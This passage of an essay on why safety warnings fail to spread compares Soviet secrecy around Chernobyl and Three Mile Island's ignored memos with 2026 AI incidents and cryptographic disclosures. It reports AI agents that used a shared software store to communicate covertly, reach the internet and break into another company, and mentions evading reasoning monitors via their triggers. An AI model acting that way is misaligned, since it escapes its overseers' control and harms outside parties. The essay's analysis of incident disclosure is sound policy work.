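A legal right of access would be of little use to investigators if the state had classified the evidence. States classify information to keep it from enemies, but doing so can also prevent operators from receiving safety warnings.

### Why need to know fails for faults

The need-to-know rule requires an official to guess which operators will later need to know about a fault. Operators who are left out can't correct a wrong guess, because they don't know there is anything to ask for. Borets, the Chernobyl engineer, tried to read the Leningrad shift log only because he happened to be training there, and a colleague who hadn't heard about the incident would have had no reason to try.

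Judging each person's need to know separately makes the problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 operators each have a 1 in 500 chance of ever facing the conditions that make a fault dangerous. An official could truthfully say that any one operator will almost certainly never need to know about the fault. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one operator will need to know is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86%.

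A better rule would weigh the harm that sharing a fact could prevent against the harm a leak could cause. Let *p* be the chance that a person will need the fact and *B* the harm they could then prevent. Let *q* be the chance that telling them leads to a damaging leak and *C* the harm from that leak. Sharing is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than *qC*. If *p* is 1 in 500 and *q* is 1 in 10,000, the official should share the fact unless a leak would do more than 20 times the harm that the knowledge could prevent.

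For the RBMK's control rods, *B* was the loss of a reactor and *C* was small. A foreign government could have used the fault to embarrass the Soviet Union, but hardly to attack it. To exploit the fault, a saboteur would have needed access to the control room to withdraw nearly all the rods.

Restricting information also stops people from combining what they know. According to Dyatlov, RBMK crews saw unexplained power alarms after scrams. They could have given the designers more observations, and the designers could have told the crews the cause.

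### Two ministries and the censors

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building (Sredmash) worked mainly on nuclear weapons, which its name concealed. One of its institutes designed the RBMK, a relative of the reactors that made plutonium for bombs. The Power Ministry, which ran Chernobyl, was a civilian body that also built dams and coal-fired power stations. Responsibility for the RBMK was therefore split between a ministry that did secret work and one that did ordinary civilian work.

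It is unclear how much of the silence about Leningrad came from formal classification. The station director's ban applied to the other ministry's employees as a group, and a ministry can also use secrecy rules to protect its reputation. In an organisation that built bombs, engineers probably never had to give a reason for refusing to share a document, but they took a personal risk if they shared it.

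Some safety information did pass between ministries. After the 1983 tests, the chief designer wrote to all the RBMK stations about the control rods. Secrecy between ministries therefore explains what happened to the Leningrad warning much better than it explains what happened to the warning about the rods.

Engineers in other countries could also learn about accidents from newspapers and technical journals. Open publication avoids the need-to-know problem because readers decide for themselves what is relevant. Soviet censors blocked most of this route with lists of subjects the press could not mention, including many kinds of accidents. In May 1985 the power minister, Anatoly Mayorets, ordered that the press, radio and television not report harmful effects of energy installations on staff, the public or the environment. The order was itself marked for official use only, and Grigori Medvedev,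 an engineer who had worked at Chernobyl, later made it public.

The restrictions continued after the disaster. In July 1986, a month before Soviet scientists gave their account in Vienna, the KGB (the Soviet security service) drew up a list of information about the accident to be kept secret, including anything that revealed the true causes.

### What the KGB recorded

The KGB watched the Chernobyl station for spies, saboteurs and negligence, and compiled a long record of the plant's problems. Ukraine has since declassified files from 1971 to 1988 that describe bad construction work, such as concrete that had split into layers, and more than 29 emergencies at the plant. The KGB blamed eight of these emergencies on negligence or incompetence among the staff.

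Some of the warnings reached the top of the Soviet state. In February 1979 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the builders of Chernobyl's second unit were departing from the design in ways that could lead to accidents. Columns in the turbine hall were up to ten centimetres out of line. According to Ukraine's security service, the leadership in Moscow had information in 1983 that Chernobyl was one of the country's most dangerous nuclear stations because it lacked safety equipment. A KGB report on the 1982 radiation release from Unit 1 describes measures to prevent panic and rumours.

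These reports went to people who could dismiss a manager or order an inquiry, but not to shift engineers, who could have used a plain list of what had broken and why. The KGB attributed at least 21 of the emergencies to something other than staff negligence or incompetence. Reports on those would probably have been the most useful to operators, who could have watched for the same failures. The KGB's one good reason for keeping its files closed was that a reader might identify an informant, but it could have removed the names and shared the descriptions of the faults.

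However, opening the files would probably not have prevented the explosion. Those Ukraine has published deal mostly with poor construction and discipline, and they do not show that the KGB had the warning about the control rods that operators lacked. Defects such as a crooked column or split concrete did not cause the power surge of April 1986. The files do show that the state could record faults for years without turning them into instructions for operators.

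### Encryption and the case for restriction

Some information would help an attacker far more than details of a control rod fault. Encryption, for example, relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a quicker way to solve one, every product that relies on it immediately becomes weaker. Owners have to replace the encryption method because a small software update can't fix the weakness. The replacement can take years, and until it is finished, anyone with the solution could read private messages or forge signatures.

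AI developers found such weaknesses in 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations had been going on since the summer, but the public did not learn of them for months.

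On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

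Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

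Accounts of the government's wider restrictions conflict. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because it feared China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that all three companies had paused work and that new rules might require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. The joint statement did not announce a pause, and on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

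Keeping the method secret is easy to defend whatever the truth about the pause. A hospital or bank can list where it uses vulnerable encryption, decide what to replace first and buy better equipment without knowing how the attack works. The method would add little to *B*, while *C* could include much of the world's private communication. AI also increases the number of people who could exploit a leak. Signatories of an August letter on cyber defence, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), expected AI models to carry out more frequent and more complicated attacks within months.

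Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently, by publishing them. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication helped other researchers without giving criminals anything to exploit.

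### What the restrictions cost

The government and the companies also withheld the names of the affected algorithms. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that this left people to guess. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods used on the web, were both affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on a common kind of elliptic curve.

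If Valsorda's inference is correct, it shows how hard it is to give useful advice about a weakness without revealing where it is. Attackers often locate weaknesses in ordinary software by comparing a program before and after a repair, so secrecy about the algorithm may have confused ordinary owners more than it delayed skilled attackers. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed replacements that break important systems.

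Naming the algorithm would still have carried some risk, because rivals who know that a problem has a solution know where to spend their effort. But silence also causes harm while it lasts. The NSA itself warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and that some devices can never switch to new methods. A company that sent sensitive files or bought such devices in the autumn could not undo that in December.

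Outsiders also have to take the official assurances on trust. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to information if they spoke. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret that have nothing to do with repairing it. Sredmash had similarly mixed duties, since it made weapons and also held the safety record of a civilian reactor.

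Giving more people security clearances would help somewhat. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked sharing threats and incidents second among their priorities for AI security. The study also calls for governments to share classified intelligence about threats with AI developers, and for vetting suited to people who work with sensitive AI capabilities. But cleared employees could not pass what they read to uncleared colleagues. If the on-call staff who examined the network scan at OpenAI on 27 June had lacked clearance, their cleared colleagues could not have shown them a classified warning about such behaviour.

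### Careful disclosure without a pause

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to protect them, but she opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a method because others have tried for years to break it and failed, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

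OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses independently, which is some evidence for her argument. If two companies can find them within months, a third may well follow, and a pause in America would mainly deprive defenders of advance notice.

Her argument is weaker against theft, the danger that reportedly worried intelligence officials. A foreign government that would need a year to find an attack itself might copy it from an AI developer in a day. Research produces findings that can be stolen even if nobody publishes them. A pause would limit what a thief could take, but it would not protect findings already stored on the companies' computers, which need better security whether or not the research continues.

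One proposed rule would also restrict customers. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering limiting how far commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Such limits could also obstruct defenders. Hugging Face's staff had this problem in July, when safeguards on leading models blocked them from using the models to analyse the log of a real attack.

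### Telling the maker first

Software companies already have a procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for information that is dangerous now but will be useful to everyone later. The person who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who confirms it, prepares a fix and agrees on a publication date with the finder. On that date the maker releases the fix with a notice saying which versions have the flaw and how serious it is. The finder may hold back the technical details longer, so that users have time to install the fix.

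A deadline keeps a software maker from delaying a repair indefinitely. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker issues a repair in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details. When attackers are already using a flaw, the team allows only seven days for a repair, because keeping the flaw secret then helps the attackers. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. This lets users know that a problem exists without giving attackers a technical description.

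OpenAI followed the first step of this procedure when it told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory. The procedure is harder to apply to cryptography, because no single maker can repair a mathematical method that thousands of products use. The government can coordinate the replacement, but a rule giving an intelligence agency a secret first look at the flaw would not by itself require the agency to tell the people who have to replace the method, or set a date for telling them.

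When an AI model misbehaves, its developer is both the maker and usually the first to know, so a rule of telling the maker first can leave other companies uninformed. Other developers may have the same problem in their own models and need to hear about it before anyone has found a complete repair. The RBMK stations were in a similar position in 1983. Introducing a new control rod would take time, but operators could have kept more rods in the core in the meantime if someone had explained why.

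### Dividing up an incident report

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion contains both kinds of information. The table sorts its main elements, along with details that OpenAI would have had but should not have published.

| Detail | What another developer could do with it | What an attacker could do with it | Who should get it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure: agents used a shared software store to communicate and reach the internet | Look for shared services connected to its own sandboxes | Very little | Everyone, as soon as the developer has confirmed it |
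| Missed signal: staff traced a network scan to a hacking test and let the test continue | Change the instructions for on-call staff | Very little | Everyone, at once |
| Delay: more than five and a half hours between the alert of 19 July and the first steps to stop the tests | Set and rehearse a time limit | Estimate how long an intrusion might last | Everyone, once the response is faster |
| Repair: monitors that read agents' reasoning, and a rule for pausing | Copy the arrangement | Evade the monitors, if the description includes their exact triggers | Everyone, without the triggers |
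| Exact instructions and settings of the test | Repeat it on its own models | Possibly set up agents for a real attack | Other developers, in private |
| Commands that exploit an unrepaired flaw; working passwords | Almost nothing, unless it runs the same software | Break in | The maker or owner only, until the repair |

The first four rows contain most of what another company would need to avoid the same mistakes, and none of them requires a working attack. In late June, OpenAI could have sent a warning of a few sentences that covered the first two rows without mentioning the flaw in Artifactory.

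Deciding whether to share the test instructions is harder. Developers need them to test whether their own models would behave the same way, but a capable model might turn a partial description into a complete attack. A detail that was safe to publish in 2024 may not be safe now, so developers should use current models to check which details to restrict. They could give a model a draft of the report and see whether it can reconstruct the attack in an isolated copy of the system.

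Anyone who withholds a detail should have to state what it would let a reader do that they could not already do. This would make it harder to hide commercial secrets or embarrassing facts by claiming that they endanger the public. Sredmash would have struggled to give such a reason for hiding what happened at Leningrad from the crews of other RBMKs.

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily give a security reason for withholding their cryptographic methods, but it is more doubtful that security justifies withholding the dates. An exact date might help a rival work out which model made the discovery and how much computing it took. The month would reveal much less, and would let outsiders judge whether the warning of 2 December came as soon as it could have.

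## Competition, reputation and legal liability

Most AI incidents involve nothing that a state would classify, so a company that hides one usually has a commercial or legal motive. Disclosing it could help rivals, drive away customers and investors, or provide evidence for use in court.

A company that fears a lawsuit or damage to its reputation could still warn other developers in private. This is harder for a company that fears competition, because the developers who need the warning are also the rivals who would benefit from the information.

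### What Soviet officials feared

The Soviet Union had no real counterpart to market rivalry or civil suits. RBMK stations did not compete for customers, and people living near Leningrad had no practical way to sue over a radioactive release that nobody had told them about.

Soviet managers had production targets instead, set by the electricity plan that Abakumov blamed for the restart at Leningrad. A manager who reported a design fault risked a long shutdown or a lower power limit, either of which would probably have made him miss the plan. But the plan gave him no reason to want staff at other stations to stay ignorant of the fault, whereas a company may gain when a rival wastes months on a problem the company has already solved.

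Prestige mattered to Soviet officials much as reputation matters to a company. Those who left the control rods out of the papers for Vienna were presumably protecting the standing of Soviet engineering, and perhaps their own. Personal blame took the place of legal liability. Dyatlov went to prison, while engineers at an AI developer mostly risk their employer's money and their own jobs. Soviet engineers therefore had more reason to fear signing a report, but courts that could demand the files were much less of a threat to their ministries.

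Warnings about RBMK reactors failed to spread in the Soviet Union even without market rivalry or lawsuits. Removing both from the AI industry might therefore not be enough to make developers share their own warnings.

### A two-company example

Suppose two companies each know of a fault that the other has missed. If a company tells its rival, it is worse off by 3 (the numbers here are invented) because of lost advantage, embarrassment and legal risk, and the rival is better off by 5. If both share, each gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. If neither shares, each gets 0. But whatever the rival does, a company does better by 3 if it stays silent. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, two companies that each act in their own interest both stay silent and get 0, when each could have had 2.

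Now suppose that an accident at the rival would also hurt this company, because customers would abandon the whole industry or legislators would restrict all of it. If the company's silence raises the rival's chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, and the company would lose 200 in an accident there, it loses 4 on average by staying silent.

| What the companies do | This company's result if a rival's accident does not affect it | This company's result if its own silence also costs it 4 |
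|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2 | 2 |
| Only this company shares | −3 | −3 |
| Only the rival shares | 5 | 1 |
| Neither shares | 0 | −4 |

With the extra cost included, a company's payoff is 1 higher if it shares than if it stays silent, whatever its rival does. A self-interested company will share once it expects a rival's accident to cost it more than disclosure would.

When the public judges an industry by its worst member, the companies in it share a reputation. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and the country closed its plants, none of which was an RBMK. American operators had seen the same danger after Three Mile Island and set up a shared body to exchange warnings. A shared reputation gives the most careful company a selfish reason to help the least careful one. It also gives companies a reason to keep warnings within the industry, since news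 that alarms the public hurts them all.

Companies are less certain to disclose a fault when several of them know about it. A company that believes it is the only one to know will disclose, because it would lose 3 by disclosing and 4 by staying silent. If two companies know and a third does not, each would prefer the other to disclose. When the two can't coordinate and both reason alike, each discloses with probability 1/4, because waiting then loses 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average, the same as disclosing. The chance that nobody warns the third company is 3/4 × 3/4, or about 56%.

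The Leningrad warning did not get beyond one ministry, even though the Soviet state owned every RBMK. By the same logic, a single owner should share most readily, since it bears the cost of every accident. But the officials who could have passed the warning on would have been embarrassed by it, while other people would have borne most of the cost of an accident at another ministry's station. The example treats each company as one person, so it can also be wrong about an AI developer if the managers who approve disclosures answer for lawsuits and lost sales but not for a rival's accident.

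Anthropic appears to believe that the public will judge AI developers together. When it applied to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors about "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI", even one that its own models had not caused (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The public probably would judge developers together after a disaster. But after a smaller incident, customers can easily move to another company's model, so rivals may even profit. A near miss looks like one of these smaller incidents when a company has to decide whether to share it.

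### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence about the competitive motive concerns the speed of research rather than an accident. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was accelerating its own work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

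They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

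Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the details were confidential and might help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

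Anthropic's stated reason is believable, because it withheld technical evidence but allowed conclusions that reflected badly on the company. If it had cared only about its image, it would have objected more to those conclusions than to the release of training data. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

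Anthropic had also been more relaxed about a review of a different subject. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claims about whether its models might act against human intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

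Competition is a weaker explanation for a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its best estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A rival could have gained almost nothing from learning that Anthropic was unsure. The company may simply have wanted a shorter public text.

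On 27 November a British House of Commons committee asked for the redacted material. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish material, but does not prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in private. The committee does not compete with Anthropic, so the company's remaining worry would have to be a leak, and it had already accepted some risk of a leak by giving METR access.

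Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if METR could not have published without them. Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. A redacted assessment is better than Anthropic's word alone, but other researchers can't find mistakes in evidence they haven't seen.

Incident reports usually contain much less that a rival could use. A developer can tell others that its agents left each other notes in a software store without explaining how it trained them. Leaving out the training is harder when it caused the behaviour. OpenAI could hardly explain fully why its research model was so persistent without describing methods that competitors might want to copy.

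### What investors learn

American law requires companies that offer shares to the public to describe their business risks. In its filing, Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to these risks, while SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250. Alongside the usual warnings, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which could lead to safety incidents and damage its reputation.

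These pages show that a company can be very frank about danger in general and still sell shares, but they are less useful to an engineer at another company. Investors who lose money can sue over a misleading filing, so companies have good reason to list everything that might go wrong. They have much less reason to describe a near miss, because the legal test is what would matter to an investor, and an agent that escaped its sandbox and harmed nobody may have cost the company nothing. Anthropic could meet its disclosure duty by warning that its agents might take harmful actions on their own, without reporting how often they had already tried to.

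Disclosure can also attract people. In their letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders presented the company as "deeply values-driven" and founded largely to avoid AI's dangers. Such a company can gain from a record of candour and has more to lose if it is caught hiding an incident. Secrecy has also hurt other developers. Meta's brief statement about its model's break-in drew a letter from a senator, and Australia's prime minister complained about OpenAI's delay as well as the intrusion itself.

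But these examples come only from companies that kept quiet about an incident and were found out. Nobody can count the incidents that companies hid successfully, or say what they gained by hiding them. If being exposed by someone else harms a company three times as much as admitting the incident, then hiding it harms the company less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. That chance is fairly high when an AI agent breaks into another company, because it leaves traces there. It may be close to zero when a failure stays on the developer's own network, and the trust the developer expects to earn by disclosing then has to outweigh all the harm that disclosure would do to it.

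### The attorneys general and OpenAI's records

On 3 August 2026 fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face intrusion. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and hand over documents, internal communications and model logs (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). They also wanted OpenAI to protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and to stop this type of testing until it could show it could contain the models. They thought the intrusion might raise questions under consumer protection and privacy laws, but had not filed a lawsuit.

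Alabama went further on 24 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents and data. His office said in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

Two days later, OpenAI published its technical report, in which it admitted that its on-call staff had let the test continue on 27 June. A claimant in a negligence case usually has to show that a company did not take reasonable care, and a record that staff knew of a problem and carried on is valuable evidence. Lawyers would also notice OpenAI's statement in its blog post that early signals "should have" led to a faster response, since negligence is a failure to do what one should have done.

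The subpoena had probably made that admission less risky, because investigators could demand the same records whether or not OpenAI published them. Fear of liability discourages disclosure more before outsiders know there is anything to ask for. If OpenAI had sent other developers a written warning in June, it would have created evidence against itself before anyone had been harmed.

A demand for records can also change what staff write down next time. OpenAI is not allowed to destroy evidence that it knows investigators want, but companies don't have to put every suspicion in writing. Managers can also have lawyers direct an investigation so that legal privilege protects its findings. Liability can thus stop staff from recording a warning at all, so that even their own colleagues can't learn from it, whereas competition mainly discourages companies from passing warnings on.

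Lawsuits and investigations also reveal facts that companies would rather keep secret. No Soviet prosecutor or claimant could have forced the Ministry of Medium Machine Building to produce its papers on the Leningrad accident. A state attorney general can at least try to make OpenAI explain what its employees knew, a question METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to examine.

### Antitrust law as an obstacle

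Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers. Even exchanging information can be illegal if it helps them restrict competition. An AI developer's lawyers might therefore advise against regular private meetings with rivals, whatever the subject.

Sharing an incident report seems to carry little antitrust risk. A warning that AI agents can escape through a shared software store does not help rivals fix prices or limit supply. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

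AI developers also already have a way around the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the forum's member companies signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, designed the agreement to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. OpenAI therefore had a lawful way to share at least some warnings more than a year before its staff found the message board.

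It is less clear whether the agreement covered the message board. The vulnerabilities it lists are mostly ways for people to attack or misuse a model, though the dangerous capabilities it lists include "model autonomy". If OpenAI's lawyers were in doubt, a broader agreement could have helped them as much as a change in the law.

Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to acting together on a warning than to sharing it. If several developers agreed to stop a type of test, delay releases or slow training, they would be limiting what they offer customers, and an official could see this as a cartel even if the motive was safety. A legal exemption would be more useful for such agreements than for incident reports.

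### What legal protection would remove

The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, competitive disadvantage or liability. It also argues that sharing a warning should not by itself trigger a duty to report to the government. Its members have an interest in this argument because the duty would fall on them. Still, it is plausible that companies would share less if each private warning started an official inquiry.

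Legislators could protect sharing without protecting the conduct that led to the incident. American federal courts already refuse to accept a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so that fear of a lawsuit does not discourage repairs. A similar rule could keep a warning to other developers out of evidence while leaving the original logs and staff testimony available to claimants. In the two-company example, if legal risk made up 1 of the 3 that a company loses by disclosing an incident, this rule would reduce the loss to 2. A company that expected to lose 2.5 from a rival's accident would then share, which it would not have done before. The rule would not reduce the part of the loss that comes from helping a competitor.

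Wider protection could shield negligent companies. If OpenAI could have gained immunity in June by sending a short warning to its rivals, it would have had less reason to stop its own tests. Companies that receive warnings should not gain immunity either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver was ruled negligent, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. On that reasoning, a developer that ignored a rival's warning could not defend itself by showing that everyone else had ignored it too. This gives developers more reason to act on a warning, though some lawyers may conclude that their company is safer not receiving one.

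Kierans and colleagues think that careful documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They rely partly on research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field, who said that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its exposure. This is convincing for a company whose records show that it acted on what it knew, but if a company recorded a warning and did nothing, its records can increase its liability.

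Liability has also helped people learn from failures. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled records of malpractice claims and used them to improve practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Patients' lawsuits had produced detailed files that hospitals might never have compiled voluntarily. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, want insurers to build a similar shared database for AI and to ask for a proper technical investigation before settling a major claim.

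Insurance could also make companies pay for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law that caps the nuclear industry's liability, the owners of other reactors must contribute if one plant's accident costs more than its own insurance covers. Every owner therefore has money at stake in every plant, although the cap leaves part of the damage from a very large accident to others. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier AI developers might set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its members. The members would then lose money when a rival had an accident, even if the public did not blame them. They would also share a financial reason to play down incidents.

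## Warnings that were passed on and still not acted upon

In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), an American maker of nuclear reactors, described in writing the mistake that operators at Three Mile Island would make thirteen months later. No law stopped the company from telling the power stations that used its reactors. Those stations were its customers, not its rivals, and nobody at B&W seems to have wanted to hide the problem. The warning still never reached the operators, which suggests that secrecy is not the main reason people fail to learn from precursor incidents.

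### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

In a B&W reactor, pumps push water through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high. The operators had no gauge showing how much water was around the fuel, so they judged it by the level in the pressuriser.

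This method fails if the relief valve sticks open. The pressure drops, water in the core starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rises even though the reactor is losing water. Operators were trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a jump in pressure could damage the pipes. An operator who followed this training would turn down the emergency pumps while the core needed more water.

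That happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. The valve stuck open, the level rose and the operators cut back the emergency water. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed a second valve behind the first. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so the fuel gave off little heat and was not damaged. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, defends the Three Mile Island crew, who made the same mistake eighteen months later.

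### The memos at Babcock & Wilcox

Davis-Besse did not tell other plants about its incident, but B&W and the NRC both investigated it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) later traced what happened to their findings.

On 1 November 1977, Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer, wrote to seven colleagues suggesting that customers needed better guidance on when to turn off the emergency pumps. Frank Walters, from the department that advised customers, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training. He was right about the training, but it was based on the assumption that pressure and water level would fall together in a leak, and the Davis-Besse incident had just shown that they might not.

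Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, then wrote to the company's licensing manager on 9 February 1978. He warned that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed a simple rule for when operators could stop the pumps, and revised it a week later after talking to colleagues.

The customer service department did not send out the rule. Its staff worried that if the pumps kept running, the pressuriser would fill and force water through pipes meant for steam. On 3 August its manager, Donald Hallman, asked another department to settle the question. He acknowledged in his memo that customers had not been told, and that the current practice might uncover a core. When the accident happened almost eight months later, B&W had still not sent new instructions.

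Hallman's question was reasonable, but a burst drain pipe, though expensive, would have been far less serious than an uncovered core, which could destroy the reactor. B&W could have sent Dunn's rule as a temporary instruction and studied the pipes afterwards. Instead, it left the old practice in force while the question was open, although nobody had shown that the practice was safe.

People outside the company also saw the danger. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators might well be misled in this way. Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the same problem, and his work reached B&W and the NRC. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, kept asking questions about Davis-Besse and finally took his concerns to two NRC commissioners on 22 March 1979.

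### Six days later

Three Mile Island's second reactor was running at 97% power at four in the morning on 28 March when pumps supplying water to its steam generators stopped. The relief valve opened and stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, but the operators turned them down when they saw the pressuriser filling. They did not close the second valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. By then the reactor had lost much of its water, and about half the core melted.

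The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. Dunn's rule would have required them to do so. By July, newspapers were reporting that B&W's analyses might have prevented the accident if operators had received them in time. The NRC's staff responded to that claim in a memo, *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*.

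The operators at Three Mile Island did not know about the earlier event, just as the operators at Chernobyl did not know about the one at Leningrad. Operators who never receive a warning cannot tell whether someone suppressed it or forgot to send it. To find out, an investigator has to look on the sender's side for a rule against sharing, a refused request or a punishment. At Leningrad, the director had banned sharing the shift log. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission, had B&W's memos, questioned the people who wrote them, and found delay. It wrote that B&W and the NRC had "disregarded" several earlier warnings.

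### When nobody owns the follow-up

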